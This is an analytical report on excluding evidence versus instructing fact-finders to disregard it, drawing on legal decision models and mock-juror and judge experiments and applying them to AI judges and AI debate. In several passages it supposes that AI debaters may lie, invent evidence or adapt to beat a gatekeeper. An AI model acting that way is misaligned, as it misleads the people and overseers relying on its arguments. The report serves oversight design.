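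Lempert uses this kind of reasoning to argue that courts should seldom exclude strong evidence merely because jurors will overvalue it. Treating a likelihood ratio of 2 as 20 may well change the verdict, but treating 100 as 1,000 usually won't, because evidence that strong settles the matter either way. In Lempert's second case, showing jurors the evidence leads to the wrong verdict only if the other evidence puts the probability between about 0.001 and 0.01, while withholding it leads to the wrong verdict anywhere from 0.01 to 0.50.

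Jurors can overvalue evidence by comparing the wrong probabilities. In Lempert's example, a defendant pleads guilty and later withdraws the plea. Jurors may compare how often guilty and innocent people plead guilty, when they should compare how often each group pleads guilty and then withdraws the plea. The second comparison is much less damning. An AI judge would make the same error if it treated a low score on a first draft as a score on the revision.

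Evidence can also change a verdict without changing anyone's estimate of the facts. A juror who thinks convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one needs a 0.91 probability of guilt to convict. If the juror learns something unpleasant about the defendant and comes to see a wrongful conviction as only five times as bad, 0.83 is enough. A defendant whose probability of guilt is 0.87 would then be convicted, even if the juror weighed the evidence perfectly. Designers of an AI judge can address this in a way that courts can't, by asking the model for a probability and applying the threshold in code.

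### When an instruction partly works

A simple way to represent residual influence is to put an exponent r on the perceived ratio:

effective ratio = M^r

An exponent of 1 means the instruction to disregard had no effect, and 0 means it worked completely. The economist David Grether also used exponents in his 1980 model of faulty updating, which Whitmeyer cites.

With an exponent of 0.25, the perceived ratio of 6 shrinks to about 1.57, close to the true ratio of 1.5. The AI judge then puts the probability at 0.44 when the other odds are 1:2 and at 0.56 when they are 4:5, and gets both verdicts right. Because the judge does not ignore the approval completely, it gives it nearly the correct weight. The exponent that would match the true ratio exactly is ln L / ln M, here about 0.23.

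A smaller exponent would leave the effective ratio between 1 and 1.5. The AI judge would then give the approval too little weight, but it could not do worse than if it had never seen the approval, because any evidence strong enough to change the verdict when discounted would also change it at full weight. Whitmeyer reports a more general form of this result. People who underreact to evidence never do worse with it than without it, whereas the losses of people who overreact have no limit.

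This changes if the item should count for nothing. The "prior score" in the experiment by Kapetanovic and colleagues was a random number, so its true ratio was 1. If an AI judge treats such a score as having a ratio of 6 and an instruction to disregard it leaves an exponent of 0.25, the remaining ratio of 1.57 is pure error. It raises a probability of 0.44 to 0.56 and reverses the verdict. The same applies to a coerced confession, which should legally have no effect. The exponent must be zero in these cases, and withholding the item achieves that without relying on the fact-finder to ignore it.

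Designers also can't count on the exponent happening to correct for overvalued items. If the AI judge treats the approval as having a ratio of 100, an exponent of 0.25 leaves an effective ratio of about 3.2, twice what it should be. Only experiments can show how large the exponent is for jurors or language models, and it may vary with the item and the wording of the instruction.

Iqbal and Rainforth (2026), in *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers*, study the general problem of choosing data for someone else who will act on it by a fixed rule, such as a regulator's statistical test or a trained model that no longer changes. They divide the expected loss into the loss that would remain if someone made the best possible use of the data and the extra loss from using the fixed rule instead. More informative data cannot increase the first part, but it can increase the second by more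 than it reduces the first.

They also find the exact condition under which more information never hurts, for rules that depend only on the probability that the evidence justifies. The expected loss, plotted against that probability, must form a concave curve, which means that a straight line between any two points on the curve never passes above it. An ideal judge meets the condition because its chance of error rises from 0 to 50% and falls back to 0, like a tent. An AI judge that accepts answers once the evidence justifies a probability of 0.4 breaks the condition, because its chance of error climbs to 40% and then jumps to 60%. Developers could estimate the curve for their own AI judge using questions to which they know the answers.

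A gatekeeper might help even a fact-finder who is too cautious. In an example from Whitmeyer, a person gains 20 by acting if a claim is true and loses 30 by acting if it is false, so acting is worthwhile only if the probability that the claim is true exceeds 0.6. The person starts at 0.5 and moves only halfway to the probability the evidence justifies. A test has three equally likely results, which justify probabilities of 0, 5/8 and 7/8. The middle result justifies acting, but the person moves only to 9/16 and does not act. A gatekeeper could report the two higher results only as "positive," which removes detail but preserves the direction of the evidence. The justified probability would then be 3/4, so the person would move to 5/8 and act on both results. This would raise the expected gain from about 4.6 to 5.

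### Gatekeepers who make mistakes

So far the gatekeeper has known which items to withhold. A real one will sometimes exclude useful material and admit damaging material. Call an item harmful if this particular fact-finder would do better without it, and helpful if the fact-finder would do better with it. Items that make no difference can be left aside. Then let:

- q be the share of the remaining items that are harmful
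- h be the average loss from showing a harmful item
- g be the average loss from withholding a helpful one
- a be the rate at which the gatekeeper wrongly admits harmful items
- b be the rate at which it wrongly excludes helpful ones

Showing everything loses q·h per item. Screening loses q·a·h from harmful items that get through and (1 − q)·b·g from helpful items that don't. Screening is therefore better when

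q · (1 − a) · h > (1 − q) · b · g

If the gatekeeper itself is expensive, its cost per item goes on the right-hand side.

In the worked example, h is 0.14 and g is 0.09. When the other odds were 1:2, overvaluing the approval led the AI judge to accept an answer with a 43% chance of being correct, which raised its chance of error from 43% to 57%, a loss of 0.14. When the odds were 4:5, withholding the approval led it to reject an answer with a 55% chance of being correct, a loss of 0.09. Suppose one item in five is harmful and the gatekeeper wrongly admits 30% of those. Screening then reduces errors overall as long as the gatekeeper wrongly excludes fewer than about 27% of helpful items. If only one item in twenty is harmful, the limit drops to about 6%. A gatekeeper that works well on debates full of manipulation could therefore cause more wrong verdicts if developers used the same settings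 on ordinary answers.

Wrong exclusions also do more harm when the fact-finder never sees the item. If the gatekeeper had only told the AI judge to disregard the approval, its residual influence would have left the odds at 4:5 and the verdict correct. Withholding items removes the influence of harmful ones but gives up this protection.

The formula treats items separately, but real evidence often can't be treated that way. Joshi argues in *Science Communication, Paternalism, and Spillovers* that pieces of evidence can interact in complex ways, so anyone who withholds some of it for someone else's benefit must be unusually well placed to know the effects. For example, a toll record and a parking ticket may both place a suspect's car in New York. Removing either one does little harm, but removing both could lose the case, and a gatekeeper that rules on each item alone would miss this.

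### Evidence that takes effort

Good's theorem assumes that evaluating evidence takes no effort, but in practice it does. Lester, Persico and Visschers (2012), in *Information Acquisition and the Exclusion of Evidence in Trials*, show that this effort alone can justify excluding evidence, even if jurors are perfectly rational. In their model, the available evidence is fixed, and exclusion changes which parts of it a juror chooses to evaluate.

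A juror must decide whether a car was going faster than 50 miles per hour, and every speed from 0 to 100 is equally likely. One piece of evidence is easy to understand and shows whether the speed was 20 or less. The other is hard to understand and shows whether it was between 10 and 50. The juror loses 100 points for a wrong verdict and also loses points for effort.

| Evidence the juror works through | Chance of a wrong verdict | Effort | Expected total cost to the juror |
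|---|---|---|---|
| Neither item | 50% | 0 | 50 |
| Easy item only | 30% | 5 | 35 |
| Hard item only | 10% | 35 | 45 |
| Both | 0% | 40 | 40 |

If the trial judge admits both items, the juror studies only the easy one. If the judge excludes the easy item, the juror's best remaining choice is to study the hard one, and the chance of a wrong verdict falls from 30% to 10%. A less informative version of the easy item would work even better. If it revealed only whether the speed was 10 or less, the juror would find it worthwhile to study both items and would never be wrong.

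Lester and colleagues also prove that excluding evidence cannot help if every item makes the others more useful and studying one item makes the next no harder to study. They think these conditions are unlikely in a contest between two sides, because the two sides' stories tend to compete for the juror's attention. They also assume a lot of the trial judge, who has to know in advance how informative and how difficult each item is, without evaluating what it shows in the case at hand.

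Experiments would have to show whether AI judges save effort in this way. A model that relies on a reviewer's score and skips a long proof would be an example. But the case for excluding evidence is weaker for AI judges than for jurors, because developers can make an AI judge answer a separate question about each item or give it more computation, while a trial judge can't make jurors think harder about the accounts.

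### Debaters who respond to the rules

All the calculations above take the evidence as given, but debaters choose what to present according to what the rules reward. In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) look for the rules that lead a listener to the right conclusion most often. Five facts bear on a question, and each favors one of two sides, so there are 32 possible combinations. The right conclusion is the side that most of the facts favor. Two debaters know all five facts, but the listener knows none and has time to hear only two. The debaters cannot lie and may present only facts in their own favor.

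If one debater speaks alone and wins by presenting any two facts, the listener is wrong in 10 combinations of facts. Accepting only certain pairs reduces this to 4. The best rule, which is wrong in 3, lets one debater present a fact and the other reply, but counts only some replies. For example, if the first debater presents fact 1, the second can win only by replying with fact 2, even though facts 3, 4 and 5 are just as informative about the right conclusion. The rule works because a debater who had fact 2 would have used it, so a different reply shows that the debater doesn't have it.

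People seem to reason in a similar way. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 58 students to imagine a debate over which of two television channels was better. An opponent had cited an expert's report on Tuesday's programs, and the students could answer with an equally favorable report on Wednesday's or Thursday's. About 69% preferred Wednesday's.

In this case, giving no credit to true information improves the verdict even though the listener reasons perfectly. The improvement depends heavily on the two-fact limit, since a listener who heard all five facts would never be wrong. Mistakes also disappear under a different rule, in which the first debater names three facts that it claims favor its side, and the second wins by showing that one of them does not. This resembles Irving and colleagues' hope that lies will be easier to refute than to tell.

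AI debaters trained to win closely fit the model's assumption that each side wants to prevail whatever the truth. They fit its other assumptions badly, because they may not have the facts, they can invent evidence, and the arguments in a real dispute are rarely equal and independent. The model gives developers a reason to experiment with rules about what counts as a reply, but little help in deciding which kinds of argument to ban.

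A later model allows the speaker to lie. *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) describes a speaker who makes a request and a listener who can check only one of two facts about it. Suppose each fact is a number between 0 and 1, and the listener should grant the request if they add up to at least 1. A listener who ignores the speaker and checks whether the first number is at least 0.5 will be wrong a quarter of the time. The listener does better by letting the speaker choose which number to check and granting the request only if that number is at least 2/3. The listener is then wrong a sixth of the time, the lowest error rate any rule can achieve. Under this rule the listener disregards a number of 0.6, although it is mildly favorable, because a speaker free to choose should be able to offer something stronger.

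Sometimes the best rule is to check at random. If a lawyer claims that two witnesses contradict each other, investigating one of them reveals nothing useful by itself, but the possibility of a check still makes false claims riskier. This model suits AI oversight better than the first, since an AI may well lie and a gatekeeper can often look up only a few of its quotations. The model still assumes that a check always gives the right answer and that the speaker knows the truth.

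Hard evidence can mislead a fact-finder even when no one lies. Bull and Watson argue in *Statistical evidence and the problem of robust litigation* that this can happen when a party's private information is strong compared with what the evidence shows on its face. What the evidence means then depends on why the party chose to disclose it, and the fact-finder may guess wrong. They conclude that rules excluding some relevant evidence can be justified.

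The parties may also decide what evidence gets created. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who designs an investigation and must report its result honestly to a trial judge, who decides guilt. Thirty percent of defendants are guilty. The design that wins the most convictions implicates all of the guilty and three-sevenths of the innocent. That is 60% of defendants, and exactly half of those implicated are guilty, which is just enough for the trial judge to convict them. The trial judge therefore convicts 60% of defendants and is wrong in 30% of cases, the same error rate as with no investigation, when the trial judge would acquit everyone.

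Excluding the report once it was written would gain nothing. But if a gatekeeper announced beforehand that it would admit only complete investigations, the prosecutor would have a reason to conduct one, since convicting 30% of defendants is better for the prosecutor than convicting none, and every verdict would be correct. This works only if the prosecutor believes the gatekeeper will enforce the rule and the gatekeeper can recognize an incomplete investigation. Developers of AI debate may be able to partly meet both conditions by fixing the rule in code and recording every search a debater runs.

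Other rules could change the evidence in less welcome ways. In *Information Gatekeepers*, Brocas, Carrillo and Palfrey model two adversaries who pay to gather public information. When gathering becomes more expensive for one side, that side gathers less and the other gathers more, and people in their laboratory experiment behaved much as the model predicts. Banning a type of source that only one debater relies on might likewise lead that debater to gather less and the opponent to gather more. But in *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure*, Whitmeyer and Zhang (2022) find that, in a model with a single sender, the receiver is better off if the sender must pay to have evidence certified.

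These models generally assume that the parties understand the rules and respond optimally. Lawyers only approximate this, but AI debaters may come closer, because they can train on thousands of debates under the same gatekeeper. A rule that removes the misleading arguments from old transcripts may therefore work less well on debaters that have trained against it.

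## Experiments with jurors told to disregard evidence

Psychologists test whether jurors can disregard evidence by recruiting mock jurors, often college students, who watch, hear or read about an invented case and then give a verdict. They use this method because nobody can rerun a real trial with one piece of evidence removed.

### How the experiments work

Everyone gets the same case except for one item, such as a wiretapped confession. The fullest version of the design assigns people at random to three groups. The conviction rates in this table are invented for illustration:

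| What the mock jurors hear | Conviction rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the item | 40% |
| The item, which they may use | 70% |
| The item, then an instruction to disregard it | 50% |

Residual influence is the gap between 50% and 40%. The gap between 70% and 50% measures how much the instruction helped, which is what a trial judge wants to know when the jury has already heard the item. Someone deciding whether to withhold the item needs to know the residual influence, because withholding it puts the fact-finder in the same position as the 40% group.

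The three groups also give a rough estimate of r, the exponent for residual influence (0 for an instruction that works completely, 1 for one that does nothing):

r ≈ ln(odds of conviction after the instruction / odds without the item) ÷ ln(odds with the item admitted / odds without the item)

In the invented example, r is about 0.32. The estimate assumes that jurors' leanings on the rest of the evidence follow a logistic distribution, which resembles a bell curve.

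Many experiments leave out one of the groups. Some compare only jurors who heard the item and the instruction with jurors who never heard the item. Sklansky likens this to testing a drug by comparing treated patients with people who never had the disease. Such a comparison can show whether an instruction works perfectly, but not whether it works at all. This is a fair objection to using these experiments to dismiss instructions, but the comparison is the right one for choosing between giving an instruction and withholding the item.

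A lawyer usually objects before evidence is excluded, and the objection may influence jurors too. Wilson, Spellman and York (2014), in *Beyond Instructions to Disregard*, suspected that an objection draws attention to the testimony and suggests that it is damaging. They added conditions that separated the objection from the testimony. Objections increased mock jurors' use of incriminating testimony, while random interruptions decreased it. Some of the residual influence that researchers measure may therefore come from the objection. A gatekeeper that rules before the fact-finder sees anything avoids this problem as well.

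### The average across 48 studies

Steblay, Hosch and colleagues (2006), in *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*, combined 175 statistical tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants in total. They found that inadmissible evidence moved verdicts in the direction it pointed and that an instruction to disregard it did not fully remove the effect. They called the remaining effect small but "quite robust," and it appeared whether the evidence favored the prosecution or the defense. They had expected the instructions to be ineffective and even counterproductive.

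Excluded evidence that favored the prosecution influenced jurors less when the judge gave a reason they could appreciate, for example that the evidence was unreliable, hearsay or irrelevant, than when the judge gave no reason or said that the police had obtained it illegally. A general reminder at the end of the trial to disregard anything the judge had excluded was also associated with less influence. Only four tests measured verdicts after jurors had deliberated. They suggested that discussion helps jurors disregard excluded evidence, but they are too few to settle the matter.

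Steblay and colleagues also found that evidence had a significant impact when a lawyer objected to it and the judge then admitted it. This fits the suspicion that objections draw attention to the evidence.

The average effect is small, but results vary so widely that it is a poor guide to how a particular item of evidence will affect jurors. In the 33 published studies that Sklansky lists, instructions to disregard evidence sometimes worked, sometimes failed and sometimes backfired. In an early University of Chicago experiment, mock jurors in a car accident case awarded more money when they were told to disregard the defendant's insurance than when they heard about it without any instruction. In a 1966 study, three of four mock juries followed an instruction to ignore news reports about the case, and the fourth relied on the reports. Few researchers have tried to repeat one another's experiments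 exactly, and those who used similar designs generally got different results.

The absence of unpublished studies could also distort the average. Steblay and colleagues calculated how many unpublished studies finding no effect would be needed to cancel their results, and the numbers were large enough to suggest that the effects are real. Sklansky points out that this calculation doesn't give a straightforward estimate of how much selective publication has inflated or shrunk the effects.

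### Unable or unwilling?

A juror who uses excluded evidence may have tried and failed to ignore it, or may not have wanted to ignore it. Better reasons for ignoring the evidence might persuade an unwilling juror but would do little for one who can't comply, so withholding the evidence is safer in that case.

In 1997 the psychologists Saul Kassin and Samuel Sommers gave 81 mock jurors a case with an incriminating wiretap. The judge told some jurors to disregard it because the recording was unreliable, and others because it was illegally obtained. According to Sklansky, jurors followed the instruction if they thought the wiretap was unreliable, but less consistently if they thought it was merely illegal. Jurors told it was illegal also returned more guilty verdicts. Both groups knew about the wiretap, so an inability to forget it cannot explain the difference. They seem to have cared more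 about reaching the right verdict than about obeying the judge.

But this result is weaker evidence than it seems that people can disregard what they have heard. Jurors who are told that a recording is unreliable may conclude that it proves almost nothing, and then ignoring it takes no special self-control. The illegal wiretap is a better test of obedience, because its illegality gives jurors no reason to doubt what they heard. Jurors were worse at disregarding it.

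*Inducing Jurors to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Pickel, 1995) tested whether explaining the law helps jurors follow a ruling to exclude evidence. In two experiments, college students listened to an audiotape of a theft trial in which the defense objected to testimony that favored the prosecution. The testimony was either hearsay or a report of the defendant's prior conviction. The judge admitted it for one group, excluded it for a second, and, for a third, excluded it and explained the legal basis for the ruling. A fourth group heard no such testimony.

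The students disregarded the hearsay with or without the explanation. They also disregarded the prior conviction when the judge simply excluded it, but not when the judge explained why. The witness's credibility did not affect their ability to disregard the testimony. A third experiment suggested that people start with different ideas about whether it is fair to use each kind of evidence to decide guilt. If jurors think a prior conviction is fair to consider, explaining the rule against it may only give them something to disagree with. The advice to "give a reason" therefore applies only to reasons that jurors accept.

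Whether inadmissible evidence favors acquittal or conviction can also matter. In Thompson, Fong and Rosenhan's *Inadmissible Evidence and Juror Verdicts* (1981), 288 junior-college students watched a videotaped trial of a man accused of robbing a liquor store and murdering its owner. They gave verdicts alone and then in groups of six. Inadmissible evidence for acquittal influenced them, but inadmissible evidence for conviction did not. If jurors were unable to put evidence aside, the side it helped should not matter much. However, the two items differed in content, so one may have been more memorable or more convincing.

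Jurors can also obey an instruction without changing their minds. In a 1994 experiment by Jeffrey Kerwin and David Shaffer, which Sklansky describes, an instruction changed the verdicts of jurors who deliberated but not their beliefs about guilt. That may be enough for a court, which needs only a verdict, but it would be less useful in an AI judge whose score is supposed to express its actual estimate of an answer's quality.

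### Why instructions might fail

The theory of reactance holds that people try to regain a freedom when someone threatens it. An order to ignore testimony may therefore make jurors want to use it. In a 1977 experiment by Sharon Wolf and David Montgomery, mock jurors ignored a police officer's inadmissible testimony unless the judge firmly told them to ignore it. Jurors who heard this admonition reported a greater desire to consider the testimony. The judge excluded it on the ground that the officer's stakeout "did not legally extend" to what he had observed about the defendant. Sklansky calls this reason bizarre and doubts that the result applies to instructions that make sense. The jurors may have resented the order because it seemed pointless.

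Another explanation is that trying to suppress a thought can make it come to mind more often. The psychologist Daniel Wegner found that people who try not to think of a white bear end up thinking of it more. The theory of ironic processes predicts that this is worse when a person's mind is busy, and jurors have to follow testimony and remember legal instructions at the same time. *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* (Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara, 2024) cites an experiment in which people under greater mental load responded more strongly to inadmissible evidence in a Stroop task. In this task, people name the color of a printed word, and they are slower when the word is already on their mind.

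Sklansky answers that judges ask jurors to leave a fact out of their reasoning, not to forget it. Jurors can do this while still remembering the fact, much as a trial judge applies a rule that makes some facts irrelevant. The distinction is sound, and it suggests that "do not count this" is a better instruction than "put this out of your mind." Sklansky accepts that it does not protect jurors from influences they fail to notice.

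Such influences could arise from the way jurors put evidence together. According to the story model, developed chiefly by the psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie, jurors build stories from the evidence and what they know of the world, and choose the one that fits best. That story then affects how they interpret new evidence. For example, jurors who hear an inadmissible statement that the defendant owed the victim money may interpret an innocent visit to the victim's house as part of a robbery. To disregard the debt later, they would also have to reconsider the visit.

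Experiments outside the courtroom suggest that disregarding evidence is difficult. Wilson and colleagues describe one in which half of the participants read that risk-takers make the best firefighters and half read that cautious people do. The researchers asked them to explain why, then revealed that the information was invented. Participants kept the explanations they had built on it and still tended to believe the relationship they had read about.

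Knowing how something turned out can have a similar effect. The political scientist Jonathan Casper studied how mock jurors decided lawsuits over allegedly illegal police searches. Some jurors learned that the search had uncovered wrongdoing, and a judge told them to disregard this. They awarded punitive damages, which punish the defendant, only 52% of the time, as the Los Angeles Times (1988) reported in *The Nation*. The rate was above 65% when the search found nothing or the jurors did not know its outcome. Knowing the outcome may have made the search seem more reasonable, even to jurors who tried to judge the officers by what the officers knew beforehand. The jurors may also have been unwilling to reward a wrongdoer.

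In Sklansky's view, the story model is more compatible with jurors following instructions to disregard evidence than its supporters think. Jurors revise their stories throughout a trial as witnesses contradict one another, so they may be able to remove a fact as well as add one. They could also decide which evidence counts before assembling a story, but only if the judge rules on an item before it has changed how they understand the rest of the case.

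Memorable evidence seems to be harder to set aside. In two experiments by Pickel, Karam and Warner (2009), mock jurors ignored inadmissible evidence if it was neutral but not if it was unusual. Being unusual doesn't obviously make evidence seem fair to use, so this finding points more toward inability than the wiretap result does. Both explanations probably apply, in proportions that vary with the evidence.

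### Four aids to disregarding

Sandberg and colleagues looked for ways to make instructions work better. Their case involved a defendant who shot a man in a bar fight and claimed self-defense. Mock jurors read a written summary that mentioned an old conviction of the defendant's, followed by the judge's instruction to disregard it. The researchers tested four additions to the instruction:

- The defense lawyer suggested that the prosecution had brought up the conviction because its case was weak.
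- The judge explained that old convictions are less relevant than recent ones.
- The jurors promised at the start to disregard any inadmissible evidence.
- The jurors gave advice to help future jurors disregard such evidence.

The idea of raising suspicion came from 1997 experiments by Steven Fein and colleagues, in which jurors who had reason to question why someone had introduced the evidence convicted at about the same rate as jurors who had never heard it. The promise drew on research into sales techniques, which found that people tend to stick with an initial commitment. The request for advice came from consumer research, in which people were more willing to buy from a company that had asked for their opinion.

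The first study used a factorial design to test all 16 combinations of the four aids on 322 participants. No aid had a significant effect alone. The only significant result was the interaction of all four (p = 0.03). The reported rate of not-guilty verdicts rose from 48% with none of the aids to 60% with all four.

This is weak support for the package. The analysis tested 15 effects without correcting for the number of tests. Even if none of the aids did anything, there would be about a 54% chance of at least one effect reaching p < 0.05. A four-way interaction in this kind of analysis compares people who received none, two or four of the aids with people who received one or three, so it cannot show by itself that four aids are better than none.

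The second study, with 624 new participants, was a more direct test:

| What the mock jurors read | Guilty verdicts |
|---|---|
| No prior conviction | 70 of 161 (43.5%) |
| Prior conviction, no objection | 68 of 152 (44.7%) |
| Prior conviction and instruction to disregard | 72 of 155 (46.5%) |
| Prior conviction, instruction and all four aids | 58 of 156 (37.2%) |

The four rates did not differ significantly overall (p = 0.37). Convictions were less frequent with the package than with the instruction alone, as the researchers had predicted. The p-value for this difference was 0.049 in a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction, and 0.098 in an ordinary two-tailed test. A peer reviewer of Sandberg and colleagues' manuscript questioned the one-tailed test because no other comparison in the manuscript used one.

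A larger problem is that the prior conviction barely changed the verdicts. Sandberg and colleagues interpret the 46.5% as further evidence that instructions fail, but an instruction cannot remove an influence that is not there. The study also doesn't prove that prior convictions are harmless, because with groups of this size the data are compatible with the conviction raising the rate of guilty verdicts by as much as 12 percentage points or lowering it by as much as 10.

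If the package did have an effect, the lawyer's remark about a weak case may have made jurors doubt the prosecution in general, rather than helping them disregard the conviction. That would explain why the rate with the package was lower than the rate among people who had never read about the conviction. An AI judge could make the same mistake by scoring too generously after being warned about a low earlier score.

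### A criminal record and a wiretap

Engel, Golder and Rahal's *Who is afraid of the pink elephant?* (2026) also began by testing the effect of prior convictions and had trouble finding one. Its 1,432 participants, all US residents, listened to about five minutes of evidence in the case against Jason Wells, whose employer accused him of stealing $5,200 from a safe. The case was deliberately ambiguous, with six pieces of evidence on each side.

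About 56% of participants who were given no inadmissible evidence found Wells guilty. In five other groups, a coworker or a police officer testified about his past. The testimony ranged from suspicions about thefts at work to a conviction for stealing a customer's bag on the same premises. The odds in Engel and colleagues' (2024) working paper correspond to guilty rates between 47% and 61% in these groups, and none differed significantly from 56%.

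The researchers then replaced the criminal record with an illegal wiretap in which Wells admitted taking the money. This time the evidence had a very large effect. Four more groups heard the wiretap and different versions of an instruction to disregard it. The percentages below are converted from the reported odds, and the exponents use the formula above.

| What participants heard | Guilty verdicts | Exponent r |
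|---|---|---|
| No wiretap | 56% | |
| Wiretap, no instruction | 94% | 1 |
| Plain instruction to disregard | 82% | 0.51 |
| Instruction explaining that the wiretap violated Wells's constitutional rights | 83% | 0.52 |
| Instruction admitting that disregarding is hard and asking for an effort | 75% | 0.33 |
| Instruction plus a possible $0.50 bonus | 75% | 0.35 |

All four instructions significantly reduced guilty verdicts but left them significantly above 56%. A plain instruction removed about a third of the increase in percentage points, or half of the effect on the exponent's scale. The explanation about constitutional rights did no better than the plain instruction, which fits the earlier findings on illegally obtained evidence. Asking jurors to make an effort may have worked better, but with about 88 people in each group, the difference between 75% and 82% could easily be due to chance.

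Participants earned the bonus if their verdict matched the majority verdict of people who had not heard the wiretap, which gave them a reason to imagine the case without it. But the majority of those people had voted guilty, so if every participant had predicted the majority verdict correctly and voted to match it, the guilty rate would have been 100%. The 75% rate in this group therefore doesn't show how much of the wiretap's influence people were unable, rather than unwilling, to remove.

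The comparison with the 56% group is also imperfect because that group comes from the first of five waves of data collection, while the wiretap groups come from the last two, for which the researchers recruited people by political party. This probably matters little for the wiretap's main effect, because in a version of the case with an added arson charge, people in the same wave convicted 53% of the time without the wiretap and 95% with it. The smaller gaps between the 56% group and the groups given instructions are less certain.

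One result weakly suggests that an instruction can make jurors less likely to convict than if they had never heard the evidence. About 40% of participants who heard about the prior conviction and the request to make an effort found Wells guilty, compared with 56% of those who knew nothing about his past. The difference was no longer significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

The lack of an effect from Wells's record suggests that a gatekeeper that copies the courts' list of dangerous evidence could spend most of its effort on material that does little harm. American courts treat criminal records as some of the most prejudicial evidence, yet neither of these recent projects found that records changed verdicts. Other experiments did find an effect, though a 1973 study at the London School of Economics found one only when the earlier crime resembled the current charge.

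### Are imperfect instructions good enough?

Sklansky thinks researchers have exaggerated how badly instructions fail. Besides the missing comparison groups and the odd wording, many experiments ask whether jurors believe the defendant is guilty rather than how they would vote. Some researchers treat the lack of a statistically significant benefit as proof that an instruction did nothing, even though the sample may have been too small to detect a benefit. Psychologists may also find it more rewarding to publish evidence that the law is wrong about jurors than that it is right.

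Later authors have misreported some of the more favorable results. In the London study, an instruction completely removed the effect of a prior conviction in both a rape case and a theft case. Other papers have said that it worked in only one of the cases, worked only slightly, or did not work. Sklansky's own article begins by stating the conventional view that instructions do not work, in order to reject it, but Temple Law School's article quotes that statement as support for the view.

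Sklansky also argues that instructions to disregard evidence need not work perfectly. Jury trials are full of human error, and an instruction works well enough if the errors it leaves add little to those already there. For instance, if a rule is meant to discourage illegal searches, greatly reducing the evidence's value may be enough.

Steblay and colleagues' average effect is compatible with this argument, but the wiretap result is not. Even after a plain instruction to disregard the wiretap, the conviction rate was about 26 percentage points higher than among people who had never heard it. Most of Sklansky's objections do not apply to that experiment, because it had all three comparison groups, asked for a verdict and used an instruction that made sense. The wiretap was unusually powerful evidence, though. Sklansky accepts that some evidence is especially hard to put aside, and the Supreme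 Court has refused to rely on instructions to make jurors disregard coerced confessions. In Kassin and Sukel's *Coerced Confessions and the Jury* (1997), mock jurors who read a murder trial transcript also failed to disregard a confession that the judge had excluded.

The damage also depends on the other evidence. Researchers usually write cases that could go either way, so that any influence will show up in the verdicts. If excluded evidence raised the odds of conviction by the same ratio in every case despite a plain instruction to disregard it, it would raise a conviction rate of 56% to 82%, 10% to 29%, and 95% to 99%. Experiments on close cases therefore overstate the number of verdicts that excluded evidence would change in an ordinary set of trials, many of which are not close.

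Mock juries differ from real ones in ways that could bias the results in either direction. Participants in the second study by Sandberg and colleagues spent an average of about eight minutes on it, with nobody's freedom at stake and no checks on whether they were paying attention. Real jurors may sit through days of testimony, which gives them more evidence to weigh against the excluded item and more time to build that item into a story. Using students as mock jurors is probably a smaller problem than it seems, because comparisons of mock and real jurors have found no major, consistent differences in how they reason. But Hastie and colleagues warned in 1983 that mock jurors might be unusually careful to disregard inadmissible evidence while researchers are watching.

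The most serious limitation of the recent projects is that neither had jurors discuss the case. In Kerwin and Shaffer's experiment, an instruction to disregard evidence appeared to work completely for jurors who deliberated but only partly for those who did not. Other researchers have heard mock jurors remind one another to set excluded evidence aside. But recordings of 50 real civil juries in Arizona suggest that instructions to disregard or limit the use of evidence about insurance worked only partly, although jurors often speculated about insurance even when nobody had mentioned it.

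Whether a partly effective instruction is good enough also depends on the alternative. When jurors have heard something they shouldn't have, the court can tell them to disregard it or order a new trial, which is expensive. Sklansky thinks courts could manage without assuming that such instructions work, since most mistakes about evidence don't affect the outcome and judges could order new trials for the rest. Developers who find a forbidden item in an AI judge's prompt can often delete it and rerun the judge cheaply. An instruction that removes half of the item's influence is then a poor substitute for deleting it, unless the item also has a proper use.

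## Experiments with trial judges who have seen inadmissible evidence

A trial judge who sits without a jury usually has to read or hear an inadmissible item to rule on it, and must then decide the facts despite having seen or heard it. Such trials are common. In the year to September 2003, US federal courts held 6,845 trials without a jury and 6,103 with one. These judges are the closest human equivalent to an AI judge that receives everything in one prompt and has to work out what to ignore.

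Trial judges might be better than jurors at ignoring inadmissible evidence. They know why the rules exclude it, and they have less reason to resent a ruling they made themselves. But they also see more of it than jurors do, they may be too confident that they can ignore it, and they usually decide alone, so nobody reminds them to set it aside.

In *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?*, Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski (2005) tested 265 sitting trial judges at five judicial education conferences. The largest group, 105 of them, came from Maricopa County, Arizona. The others were federal magistrate and district judges and judges from a large city court, left unnamed at its request. Wistrich was himself a federal magistrate judge.

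Participants decided short written cases. For each case, a control group read a version without the inadmissible item. The rest read the same case with the item added, and in most scenarios they ruled on its admissibility before deciding the case. The researchers compared the control group with the participants who had excluded the item. Nobody was told that the item was admissible, so the comparison measures only the influence that remained after participants excluded it.

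| Item | Decision | Control group | Saw the item but had to ignore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlement demand of $175,000 | Average award (median) | $1,396,000 ($600,000) | $612,000 ($500,000) |
| Settlement demand of $10 million | Average award (median) | $808,000 ($700,000) | $2,210,000 ($1,000,000) |
| Privileged conversation | Found for the plaintiff | 25 of 45 (56%) | 7 of 24 (29%) |
| Complainant's sexual history | Convicted | 27 of 55 (49%) | 7 of 35 (20%) |
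| Plaintiff's old convictions | Average award (median) | $778,000 ($500,000) | $685,000 ($400,000) |
| Facts revealed under a cooperation agreement | Gave the 78-month minimum | 12 of 13 (the other went lower) | 6 of 13 |
| Outcome of a search | Found probable cause | 11 of 46 (24%) | 13 of 47 (28%) |
| Unlawfully obtained confession | Convicted | 9 of 51 (18%) | 11 of 53 (21%) |

### Items that influenced the decision

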